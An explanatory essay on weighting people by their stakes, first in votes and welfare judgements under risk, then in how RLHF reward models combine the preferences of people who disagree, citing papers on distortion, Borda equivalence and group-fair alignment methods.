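In *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024) study the worst case instead of the average. They imagine a city voting on whether to allow taller buildings to provide more affordable housing. Ten per cent of residents are renters who might lose their homes, and each would gain 100 units of utility if the proposal passed. The other 90 per cent are homeowners, and each would gain 1 unit if it failed. The proposal fails by 90 to 10, which produces 90 units of utility for every hundred residents. Passing it would have produced 1,000.

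The *distortion* of a voting rule is the largest possible ratio of the best option's total utility to the winning option's. The ratio is about 11 in the housing vote, but it has no upper limit under ordinary voting. If each renter had a million units at stake, the ratio would be more than 100,000.

Knowing how much each person has at stake limits how bad the outcome can be. For example, if there are m options and nobody's utility is below zero, each person can vote for their favourite with a weight equal to the utility it would give them.

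1. Nobody gets more utility from any option than from their favourite, so the best option's total utility cannot be larger than the total weight of all the votes.
2. The winner has at least 1/m of the total weight.
3. The winner's supporters get at least this much utility from it.

With m options, the best one is therefore at most m times as good as the winner. With four options, a vote could lose up to three quarters of the available utility.

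Improving on this is hard if voters only rank the options and we have only one number for each voter's stake. Suppose three equal groups have different favourites but all rank the same compromise second. The compromise might be as good for everyone as their favourite, or worthless to everyone. The rankings are the same in both cases, and reweighting does not help because within each case everyone has the same stake. Choosing the compromise might produce nothing, and choosing one group's favourite might produce only a third of what was possible. Flanigan and colleagues show that a rule that picks the winner partly by lottery can reduce the distortion to around the square root of m.

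Weighting votes does not improve the worst case for most other common voting rules. Even with weighted votes, they can elect an option that nobody ranks first, and such an option might give nobody any utility. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may do much better in typical elections.

Rough estimates of stakes are often good enough. If a city overestimates some people's stakes relative to other people's by up to a factor of three, the worst-case ratio rises by at most the same factor. In the housing vote, renters have 100 times as much at stake as homeowners, but a city that estimated only 20 times would still accept the proposal by 200 to 90. It would wrongly reject the proposal only if its estimate were below 9 times.

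### Should power be proportional to stakes?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey base a theory of democracy on the idea that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". By stakes they mean effects on people's interests, so merely feeling strongly about an issue does not entitle anyone to more power.

They think this explains practices that the ideal of equal power does not. Citizens have equal votes in national elections because their stakes are roughly equal, and towns decide local matters because outsiders have little at stake. When only one person has a stake in a decision, such as what that person should believe, he or she should have all the power over it. This is why a majority may not vote away someone's freedom of thought. Even elections with equal votes give no weight to people outside the electorate.

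Brighouse and Fleurbaey's argument rests on equal respect as well as on the theorem about welfare. If a whole nation votes on something that concerns one village, everyone has the same power, but the villagers must obey people who hardly care about the result. Such a vote, they argue, shows everyone equal respect only "at a low level". People have more control over their own lives if they have a larger say in decisions where they have more at stake.

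In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) agree that votes should sometimes have unequal weights, but propose a different way to set them. They compare it with Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal and with one by the political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca.

| Criterion | Supporters | What determines the weight of a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Independent proportionality | Angell and Huseby | How much this decision affects the voter's interests, compared with everyone else's |
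| Equal quantum | Goodin and Tanasoca | The voter's choice about how to divide a fixed amount of voting power, the same for everyone, among different decisions |
| Prioritarian | Brighouse and Fleurbaey | How much the decision affects the voter's interests, with more weight for people who are badly off |

Angell and Huseby imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters a great deal to one person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail if votes count equally, but they all pass if votes are weighted in proportion to stakes, and each person gets what matters most to them. The equal quantum criterion could have the same result if each person put most of their voting power into the proposal they cared about.

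The two criteria give different results when one person has more at stake overall. If each person has a fixed amount of power, someone with large stakes in ten decisions has to spread it thinly. Goodin and Tanasoca accept this because they do not want people with more property to get more votes. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money is not always a large stake. A billionaire who loses millions on an investment may be hurt less than a poor community that loses a site central to its way of life. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence because of their many interests.

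Angell and Huseby's main objection to the prioritarian criterion is that people disagree about justice. If officials use one theory of justice to set the weights, they settle a question that voters should decide. Angell and Huseby also object that the criterion can give someone who is slightly disadvantaged, and hardly cares about the result, more weight than a well-off person whose life plans depend on it. This does not seem to follow from Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula. If a person's weight is the difference between the square roots of their welfare under the two outcomes, someone whose welfare would fall from 100 to 25 has a weight of 5, while someone whose welfare would fall from 4 to 3 has a weight of only about 0.27.

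The objection about disagreement is more serious, but it also applies to Angell and Huseby. Someone has to decide whether losing a view is as bad as losing a bus route, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about the weights.

### Who would measure the stakes?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even officials who could measure everyone's stakes might need a vote, because they may know how much is at stake for people without knowing which option those people prefer. For instance, a city redesigning a railway station can be sure that wheelchair users have a lot at stake, but it may need their votes to learn which design suits them. This argument works best for groups whose stakes are obviously large. Measuring each individual's stake would require far more information, and Angell and Huseby note that collecting it could invade people's privacy.

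Voters could report their own stakes, but then they would have a reason to exaggerate. When the true stakes are 10, 2 and 3, persons 2 and 3 can outvote person 1 by each claiming a stake of 6. Turnout is harder to fake, and it sometimes gives people with higher stakes some extra weight. If 40 per cent of voters care a great deal about an issue and 60 per cent oppose them without caring much, the minority wins if more than a third of the majority stays at home.

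Flanigan and colleagues suggest combining several votes to discourage people from exaggerating their stakes. Each voter chooses a weight for each vote, and the squares of the weights can't add up to more than 1, so putting more weight on one vote leaves less for the others. If voters think that their influence on a result rises steadily with the weight they choose, and treat other people's votes as random, their best choice is to make the weights proportional to their stakes. A voter with stakes of 3 and 4 in two votes would choose weights of 0.6 and 0.8.

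But a voter with stakes of 30 and 40 would also choose 0.6 and 0.8. The method shows which issue matters more to each person, but not whether an issue matters more to one person than to another. Flanigan and colleagues therefore recommend choosing issues so that everyone has a similar total amount at stake. For example, a city could combine a vote on public transport with a vote on where to repair potholes, which mainly concerns drivers. Charging money for votes would not solve the problem, because poor people may buy fewer votes even when they have more at stake.

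Unequal votes might also undermine people's standing as equal citizens. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, and worry about the harm of publicly labelling people as less competent. Weighting votes by stakes seems less insulting, because someone with little at stake in one decision may have a lot at stake in the next. But the weights that maximise welfare can leave the same people without influence every time. If Barberà and Jackson's large country has seven people instead of three, its weight is about 2.19, and it always outvotes the two small countries, even though their inhabitants each have as much at stake as anyone else.

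Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, aim for equal influence instead of maximum welfare. When all voters' preferences are independent, they recommend weighting each representative by the square root of their constituency's population. When opinions differ sharply between constituencies, they recommend weights roughly proportional to population. Barberà and Jackson, who aim to maximize welfare, reach similar formulas under similar conditions, but only their approach would give extra weight to a country that cared more intensely about an issue.

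For general elections, equal votes seem safer, because parties would fight over the weights and whoever won could change them. Giving the people with most at stake a larger say is more promising for narrower decisions. Flanigan and colleagues mention an Australian deliberative poll on reconciliation between Indigenous and non-Indigenous people, whose organisers chose to over-represent Indigenous people in some discussion groups.

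Children, future generations and people with severe cognitive disabilities often have large stakes but cannot vote. A sum of expected utilities can include their interests directly, whereas in a vote someone else has to judge which option is better for them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore start from the principle that everyone should have their interests represented in proportion to their stakes. People should represent themselves if they can, and otherwise a suitable trustee should use their share of power.

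Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest sharing the responsibility for representing children across the whole electorate, rather than giving parents extra votes in general elections. Parents know what their children need from day to day, but may be no better than other adults at judging children's long-term political interests. However, giving every adult the same additional weight will not change the election result unless adults also change how they vote.

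### One certain loser or ten possible losers

Even when the total expected loss is the same, it may matter how the risk is shared. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 10, and a policy will reduce one person's welfare to 0. In one version, everyone knows that Ann will be the loser. In the other, a fair lottery picks the loser, so each person has a 1/10 chance of losing 10. Either way, the total expected loss is 10, and nine people end up with 10 and one with 0.

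Utilitarians are indifferent between the two versions, but people who give priority to the worse off disagree with each other. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) distinguish two approaches. The *ex ante* approach calculates each person's expected utility, then applies a rule that penalizes inequality. The *ex post* approach applies such a rule to each possible final outcome, then averages the results. The table uses sums of square roots for both.

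| Approach | Ann loses for certain | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 90 | 90 |
| Ex ante: add up the square roots of people's expected welfare | 28.5 | 30 |
| Ex post: average the sums of square roots of final welfare | 28.5 | 28.5 |

Suppes's criterion, which compares welfare place by place after sorting, does not rank either version above the other. The sorted lists of final outcomes are identical, so by anonymity the outcomes are equally good. The sorted lists of expected welfare are (0, 10, …, 10) when Ann loses and (9, 9, …, 9) for the lottery. The lottery is better in the lowest place and worse in the other nine, so the criterion leaves the pair unranked. Generalised Lorenz dominance, applied to expected welfare, ranks the lottery higher because its running totals from the bottom are never lower. Preferring the lottery on these grounds therefore requires caring about inequality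 in people's prospects as well as being impartial.

On the ex ante view, a person's greater likelihood of being affected can justify extra weight. Reducing Ann's chance of losing from 100 to 90 per cent raises her expected welfare from 0 to 1. Reducing another person's chance from 10 per cent to zero raises theirs from 9 to 10. Both changes prevent one unit of expected loss, but if we take the square root of each person's expected welfare, the first counts about six times as much. Stefánsson, in *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, defends a similar principle about survival, that if two people are otherwise alike, it is better to increase the chances of the one who is more likely to die.

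This is different from multiplying by the probability twice. Under that method, Ann's certain loss would count as 10 and the lottery as only 1, since each of the ten people would contribute 0.1 × 0.1 × 10. The method even implies that it would be better for 9 people chosen at random from 90 to lose 10 each than for Ann alone to lose 10. The ex ante sum of square roots avoids this. In a population of 90, the sum is about 281 if only Ann loses and 270 if 9 randomly chosen people do, so it is better for only Ann to lose.

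The ex post objection is that somebody will end up with 0 whatever happens, and it is no better if that person is Bob. As with the coin toss between Diamond's twins, anyone who prefers the lottery must say that a gamble can be better than all of its possible results, which violates the principle of *state dominance*. Stefánsson accepts that the principle about chances conflicts with state dominance, but argues that we have independent reasons to give up state dominance for social decisions.

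A defender of the ex ante approach can say that the fair lottery was valuable in itself, even for the person who lost. This is plausible when the alternative is to pick on Ann for no reason, but less plausible as a general account of risk. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2010) shows this with an example in which climate change will either benefit people at high latitudes and harm people at low latitudes, or do the reverse. To put numbers on this, suppose that two people with a welfare of 5 each will end up at either (1, 9) or (9, 1), with equal chances. Each still has an expected welfare of 5, so nothing is lost on the ex ante approach. But the final distribution is certain to be much more unequal, and the ex post sum of square roots falls from about 4.5 to 4.

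The ex post sum of square roots also has a problem, because it penalizes risk even when no inequality can result. Suppose the two people face the same fate, with equal chances of (1, 1) and (9, 9). The average sum of square roots is again 4, so this gamble ranks below a certain (5, 5), even if both people are indifferent between them. Fleurbaey instead proposes finding, for each possible outcome, the equal level of welfare that would be just as good, and then averaging these levels. With square roots, (1, 9) is as good as (4, 4), so the climate gamble is worth 4 and the shared gamble is worth (1 + 9)/2 = 5. This seems to be an improvement, because the rule penalizes risk only when it creates inequality. The rule ranks Ann's certain loss and the lottery equally, since the final pattern is the same either way.

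Concern for final outcomes can even conflict with what everyone would choose for themselves. In *An Argument against ex ante Pareto*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve consider options that slightly reduce everyone's expected welfare but greatly help whoever would end up worst off. One of their examples is routine breast cancer screening for women in their forties. As a simplified illustration, suppose 100 women each have a welfare of 100. Screening would lower each woman's welfare to 99, but without it one of them would fall to 10. Each woman's expected welfare is 99 with screening and 99.1 without it, so if they care only about expected welfare, all of them will refuse. Yet if we knew which woman would fall to 10, the case for screening would seem overwhelming.

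Risks are also often independent, unlike in the lottery. If ten people each have a separate 1/10 chance of losing 10, the expected total loss is still 10, but there is about a 35 per cent chance that nobody loses and a 26 per cent chance that two or more people do. Someone who judges final outcomes may care about the number of losers as well as how badly off each is.

Some decisions also affect who will exist, so the people concerned may never exist. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber's *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* gives an example in which Ann has a 50 per cent chance of existing, with a welfare of 1, whatever we choose. Under the first policy, Bob has a welfare of 1 if Ann exists and 7 if she does not. Under the second, he has 9 if she exists and 1 if she does not. The second policy gives Bob better prospects and makes no difference to Ann,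 but its expected average welfare is 3, compared with 4 for the first. Maximising the expected average would therefore mean choosing the policy that is worse for Bob, the only person affected by the choice. Under the paper's axioms, the social ranking must depend on an expected total instead. In the simplest version, each person who exists adds their welfare minus a fixed *critical level*, the welfare at which an extra life makes the outcome neither better nor worse. If that level is 1, a person with a 20 per cent chance of existing at a welfare of 6 adds 0.2 × (6 − 1) = 1. The chance of existing enters the sum once, just as the chance of a flood does. The axioms do not say what the critical level should be.

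## What weights do AI systems give the people whose preferences they learn?

Companies that train chatbots also have to combine the preferences of people who disagree. The weight each person gets depends on whom the companies recruit, how many questions each person answers and what formula the companies fit to the answers. Companies seldom decide openly how much each person should count.

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe its main steps:

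1. A language model that has already learned to write produces two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one.
2. The developers pool many people's choices and fit a *reward model* to them. This second model gives every answer a score, with higher scores for the kinds of answers that people tended to choose.
3. The developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

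After the second step, each answer has a single score. If some people like an answer and others dislike it, the method treats their disagreement as random error around one correct view.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

The second step usually relies on a formula from 1952 known as the *Bradley-Terry model*. If a person gets utility u(A) from answer A and u(B) from answer B, the probability that they choose A is

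e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)).

When A and B have equal utility, the probability of choosing A is 50 per cent. More generally, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A is u(A) − u(B). Someone who chooses A 90 per cent of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so their utility difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. Someone who chooses it 99 per cent of the time has a difference of ln 99, or about 4.6.

The formula gives people's utilities a common unit, which von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities lack, but only by assuming that people with the same utility difference between two answers choose equally consistently. Someone who reads both answers carefully will seem to care more than someone who is tired and sometimes clicks on the wrong one, even if the choice matters equally to the two people.

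Developers usually pool everyone's choices and fit the formula by finding the scores that make those choices most likely. With only two answers, the best-fitting difference in scores is the logarithm of the pooled odds. This can go wrong, as in the following example.

| | First group | Second group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Preferred answer | A | B | |
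| Utility difference | ln 9 ≈ 2.2 | ln 99 ≈ 4.6 | |
| How often they choose A | 90% | 1% | 54.4% |
| Utility difference × share of people | 1.32 for A | 1.84 for B | 0.52 for B |

If everyone makes the same number of comparisons, A wins 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 1 = 54.4 per cent of them. The reward model therefore scores A higher, even though B has the larger sum of utilities.

People's choices can express only a limited strength of preference. Each person in the first group chooses A 80 percentage points more often than B, and each person in the second chooses B 98 points more often than A. The second group's preference is about twice as strong, but each member has only about 1.2 times as much influence. In effect, a unit of utility counts 1.7 times as much if it belongs to someone in the first group. Even if the second group's preference were ten times stronger, its members could at most choose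 B every time, and A would still win 54 per cent of the comparisons.

If each group instead supplies half of the comparisons, A's share falls to 45.5 per cent and B gets the higher score, although nobody's preferences have changed. A scores higher whenever the first group supplies more than about 55 per cent of the comparisons.

Training can turn a narrow lead into a large one. In an idealised version of the third step, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(k × score), where k is larger when the penalty for changing is weaker. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often. With the pooled data, the trained model gives A 54 per cent of the time if k is 1, 85 per cent if k is 10 and 97 per cent if k is 20.

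Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, find the same bias in a more general setting. When the measured differences between answers follow a normal distribution, fitting one model to everyone's pooled choices produces a weighted average of their utility functions. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, where p is their probability of choosing the first answer. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone who is indifferent, 0.09 for someone who chooses one answer 90 per cent of the time, and about 0.01 for someone who chooses one answer 99 per cent of the time. People with stronger preferences therefore get less weight per unit of utility.

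### Who gets asked, and what can they choose?

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have recruited people through online work platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and through data companies such as Scale AI. These workers may not resemble the people who use the system, or the non-users it affects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors produces a model that serves an implicit combination of the contractors' preferences, not society's.

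Asking actual users does not necessarily solve this. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' feedback therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most students, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college. As in the vote on affordable housing in the previous section, a large group outweighs a small one that has much more at stake.

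People who supply more comparisons also get more weight. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* uses the example of an AI assistant that learns from the past reviews of 5,000 researchers who assess papers for a conference. If the developers pool all the reviews, someone who has written ten counts ten times as much as someone who has written one. Frequent reviewers tend to be senior researchers, people at top institutions and native English speakers. The developers could instead average each person's reviews and then average across people, but the result would be less precise because it would depend more on people who have supplied very little data.

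The imbalance can also grow. If the assistant suits senior researchers better, they will use it more and supply more of the data for its next version. In the course's simple model, an initial advantage of 10 per cent grows to 40 per cent after 15 rounds.

A representative sample is still not enough if people never see the answers they would prefer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers to each. Many of the answers differed in whether they reflected secular or traditional values, or whether they emphasised self-expression or security.

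People's preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41 per cent of people leaned at least as far in that direction as the models at the lower end of the range.

This matters for training because developers usually ask people to compare answers written by such models. When a model wrote four answers independently, there was on average a 15 per cent chance that at least one reflected traditional values. When none did, someone who wanted such an answer could not choose it, so giving that person more weight would not have helped. Asking a model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised the figure to 60 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries, and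 made the data public.

### Pooled fitting works like a Borda count

With more than two answers, pooled fitting resembles the *Borda count*, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. If there are three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. An option's score is therefore the number of times a voter ranks it above another option.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks answers in the same order as their Borda counts, if each answer can have any score and all pairs are equally likely to come up. Halpern and colleagues trace versions of the result back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and give a short proof:

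1. When the scores fit the pooled choices as well as possible, the formula predicts the right overall win rate for each answer. If it predicted too few wins for an answer, raising that answer's score would improve the fit.
2. According to the formula, an answer with a higher score has a better chance against any given opponent, so it has a higher predicted win rate.
3. Since the predicted win rates are correct, the scores must be in the same order as the actual win rates.

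A Borda count rewards answers that many people find acceptable, even if few people like them best. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20, even though C has the fewest first choices. A or B would win under other well-known voting rules.

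The result also depends on which other answers people see. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, the rest prefer B to A, and everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, so A wins. If a third answer is added that is a slightly worse copy of B, A still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. But B wins 40 per cent against A and all of them against its copy, so its average rises to 70 per cent and it gets the highest score. An option that nobody would choose has reversed the ranking of A and B, just as the peanut dish changed the choice between pizza and curry under relative utilitarianism.

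This can easily happen, because a language model often produces many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives each answer less weight if there are many similar ones, but someone still has to decide how to measure similarity.

A real reward model scores answers using features they share, so raising one answer's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, as a result, some reward models can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second, which violates the Pareto principle. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that giving the comparisons suitable weights can prevent this violation.

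Some developers discard even more information by collecting several judgements of each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. In the example with two groups, A's 54.4 per cent then becomes 100 per cent, and the second group has no influence on that comparison.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. When the two groups supply equal numbers of comparisons, B wins because the first group sometimes chooses it. If the first group always chose A instead, A would win 50.5 per cent of the comparisons. The second group could do little in response, since it already chooses B 99 per cent of the time.

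### How much welfare can this lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage using distortion, the same worst-case ratio that Flanigan and colleagues use for votes. The paper puts everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplies utility differences by a number β (beta) in the Bradley-Terry formula. The larger β is, the more consistently people choose the answer they prefer.

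They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. For pooled fitting without a penalty for changing the model, distortion is at most the square of this number.

| How often people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for pooled fitting |
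|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The lower limit comes from a situation much like the example with two groups. Suppose that β = 4.6 and 1 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all the others. The other 99 per cent get nothing from the special answer and about 0.0043 from each of the others. The majority's weak preference then balances the minority's strong one, so every answer wins half of its comparisons. The special answer can't be identified from the data, even though its average utility is 0.01 and each other answer's is only about 0.0043. With many answers, a guess will almost certainly be wrong and lose more than half of the available utility.

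*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion. Without scoring answers, it looks for a way of answering that people would, on average, choose at least as often as any alternative. If majority preferences form a cycle, it mixes several answers at random. But it still picks A in the example with two groups, because A wins 54.4 per cent of the comparisons. If each person gets 0 from the answer they like less, choosing A produces 72 per cent of the utility that B would. This is well within the limit in the table, so a method with the best available guarantee can still pick the wrong answer in quite simple cases.

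RLHF can do much worse when the comparisons involve different answers from those the model is likely to give. Suppose most people love answer C, like A a little and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves B. Nearly all the comparisons are between C and either A or B. Most people prefer C to both, so the minority's choices can be enough to give B a higher win rate than A. If the penalty for changing the model then keeps it from giving C very often, its answers are mainly limited to A and B, and it learns to give B. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with β.

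Oko, Ulichney and colleagues are more optimistic in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They study a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the scores can be, and find that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch, not from RLHF itself. If developers collect comparisons of answers the model tends to give, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. This suggests a practical remedy, though it would not remove the distortion that no method can avoid.

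These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. The ratios also depend on where zero utility is set. If everyone got an extra 10 units of utility from any answer, the same mistakes would hardly change the ratios.

Asking each person more questions helps only if developers keep track of who answered what. Suppose people choose between answers A and B, and half of all choices are for A. Everyone might be indifferent, or half might strongly prefer A and the other half B. The difference matters to someone who cares about inequality, but the pooled data would look the same in both cases. If each person compared the answers twice, people with strong preferences would nearly always repeat their choice, while indifferent people would change it half the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person provide enough information to maximise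 any social welfare function.

### Choosing the weights deliberately

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) proposes that developers should openly choose a weight for each person and maximise the weighted average of utilities. It points out that equal weights are also a value judgement. Several training methods now change the weights, and they give very different results in the two-group example.

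| Aim | How often the model gives A |
|---|---|
| Match the pooled choices as well as possible, then maximise the score | always |
| The same, but with equal weight for each group | never |
| Maximise the sum of utilities | never |
| Maximise the lower group's utility, where 0 is getting the less preferred answer | 68% |
| Maximise the lower group's utility, where 0 is a coin toss between A and B | 50% |
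| Maximise the sum, but let neither group lose more than 0.5 compared with a coin toss | 27% |
| Give each group its own answer | always to the first group, never to the second |

The simplest change is to give each group equal weight. Developers weight each comparison so that the groups' totals are equal, which here gives each person in the smaller group 1.5 times the weight of a person in the larger one. The result agrees with the sum of utilities only by coincidence. If the first group made up 90 per cent of the population, A would have a much larger sum of utilities than B, but equal weight per group would still favour B.

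The sign estimator, proposed by Aouad and colleagues, is meant to remove the bias against strong preferences without using groups. Ordinary fitting adjusts scores to match *how often* people choose each answer, whereas the sign estimator adjusts them only so that the answer people choose more often gets the higher score. This gives the same ranking as average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In a test with simulated people modelled on real ones, the ranking disagreed with the population's true average preferences in 8 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent for standard RLHF. In the example with two groups, preferences are not symmetric, and the sign estimator selects A, as RLHF does.

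*MaxMin-RLHF* instead applies maximin to groups. Developers fit a separate reward model for each group and train the language model to raise the average score of whichever group scores lowest. A group's size therefore doesn't affect its weight. In the example, if the less preferred answer is worth 0 to each group, giving A 68 per cent of the time produces an average of about 1.5 units for each group. A has to appear more often than B because the first group gets less from its favourite answer than the second group gets from its own.

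But we can learn only differences in utility from comparisons, and maximin depends on levels. If we instead set each group's utility from a coin toss to zero, the best policy under maximin is the coin toss, since any change makes one group worse off. Someone therefore has to decide when the two groups are equally well off, because we can't infer this from their choices between answers.

Small groups also supply less data, so their reward models are less accurate. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) finds that MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to protect the worst-served group, produces worse answers for a minority as the minority's share of the population shrinks. The paper proposes using everyone's data to learn what the groups' preferences have in common, and using each group's smaller sample only to learn what is specific to that group.

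When one person's answer does not affect anyone else, developers can avoid much of the conflict by giving different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single model that takes account of which groups a user belongs to. They aim to ensure that no fixed way of answering would be much more popular within any group than the model's own answers. This is harder than training a separate model for each group because groups can overlap. Someone can be both young and a coffee expert, for example, but can receive only one answer. The method needs only one comparison per person, but the smaller a group is, the more people developers have to sample overall.

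They tested it using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The model saw one simulated choice per person and learned how often to serve each coffee to people in six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age, expertise and having children. The table shows each method's average distortion for the group it served worst. It also includes a second test, in which another AI model rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while imitating different kinds of people.

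| Method | Coffee | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Brodkey and colleagues' method, using groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same method without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| All options equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, learning from the population as a whole was worse for the worst-off group than ignoring everyone's preferences and serving all four coffees equally often. Learning raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. The second test is weaker evidence about people because an AI model produced the ratings.

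An AI system cannot give each person a separate answer when one decision affects everyone, such as which patient should receive a kidney. For these cases, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues derive training rules in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that maximise a weighted sum of utilities while limiting the harm to any person or group. They measure each person's gain or loss against choosing between the options at random. In the example with two groups and two options, A and B, always choosing B gives the highest sum but leaves each person in the first group about 1.1 units worse off than a coin toss would. If the loss is limited to 0.5 units, the model has to choose A at least 27 per cent of the time. Developers who use such a rule have to state the weights and the limit in advance, so the people affected can see and object to them.

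## Which weighting rule should an AI system that learns values use?

Developers who want to set the weights openly still need a way to choose them. The most familiar proposal is to count everyone equally. Alternatives are to let people negotiate, to give more weight to people with more at stake, or to act only when the exact weights make no difference.

### Counting everyone equally

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that such an AI would work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as the AI, not just what they currently ask for, and combine the results. Yudkowsky wanted to include everyone because programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

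A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, argues that the AI would have to combine people's preferences by maximising a weighted sum. It applies Harsanyi's theorem with the AI in place of society.

This rule is attractive because any other rule can lead the AI to do something that everyone considers worse. Suppose a treatment is worth 1 unit to each of two people, and a developer who cares about equality gives the AI a bonus of 0.2 whenever they end up equally well off. The AI can toss a coin to decide who gets the treatment, or it can hold a lottery with a 45 per cent chance that both get it and a 55 per cent chance that neither does. The coin toss scores 1 and the lottery scores 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The AI therefore holds the lottery, even though both people would prefer the coin toss, which gives each of them a 50 per cent chance of treatment instead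 of 45 per cent.

This argument supports a weighted sum but doesn't show that the weights should be equal. The post suggests putting everyone's utilities on a common scale and adding them up, but leaves the choice of scale open. Commenters raise the problem of the *utility monster*, an imaginary person who gets far more utility from resources than anyone else and so would receive most of them. One reply is that the AI can multiply this person's utility by a small number. That works, but the number is a personal weight, and the theorem doesn't determine how small it should be. Harsanyi's impartial observer argument would give equal weights, but only by assuming that the observer has an equal chance of being anyone.

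Suppose Alice wants the AI to fill the universe with paperclips and Bob wants it to make staples. If they fight over it, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. An AI that made paperclips for certain would leave Bob worse off than fighting. A coin toss would be fairer, since it would give each of them a 50 per cent chance, but an AI that maximises a weighted sum can never strictly prefer the coin toss to both of the certain outcomes. Alice and Bob could instead toss a coin before they build the AI and give it the winner's goals. That seems a good solution, but its fairness comes from their agreement, not from the way the AI weighs their interests.

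### Objections to adding up preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should not aim to satisfy humanity's combined preferences. Its practical objection is that the answers developers collect often measure something other than welfare. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories, most may say yes, even if they also think writers should be able to refuse permission. If most of the people checking a chatbot's answers for harm do not recognise antisemitic tropes, counting their judgements equally will produce a chatbot that repeats those tropes.

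Someone who favours equal weights can accept all of this, because it concerns what to add up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish the rule a system follows from the goal the rule serves. A utilitarian could give writers a veto if that led to the best results overall.

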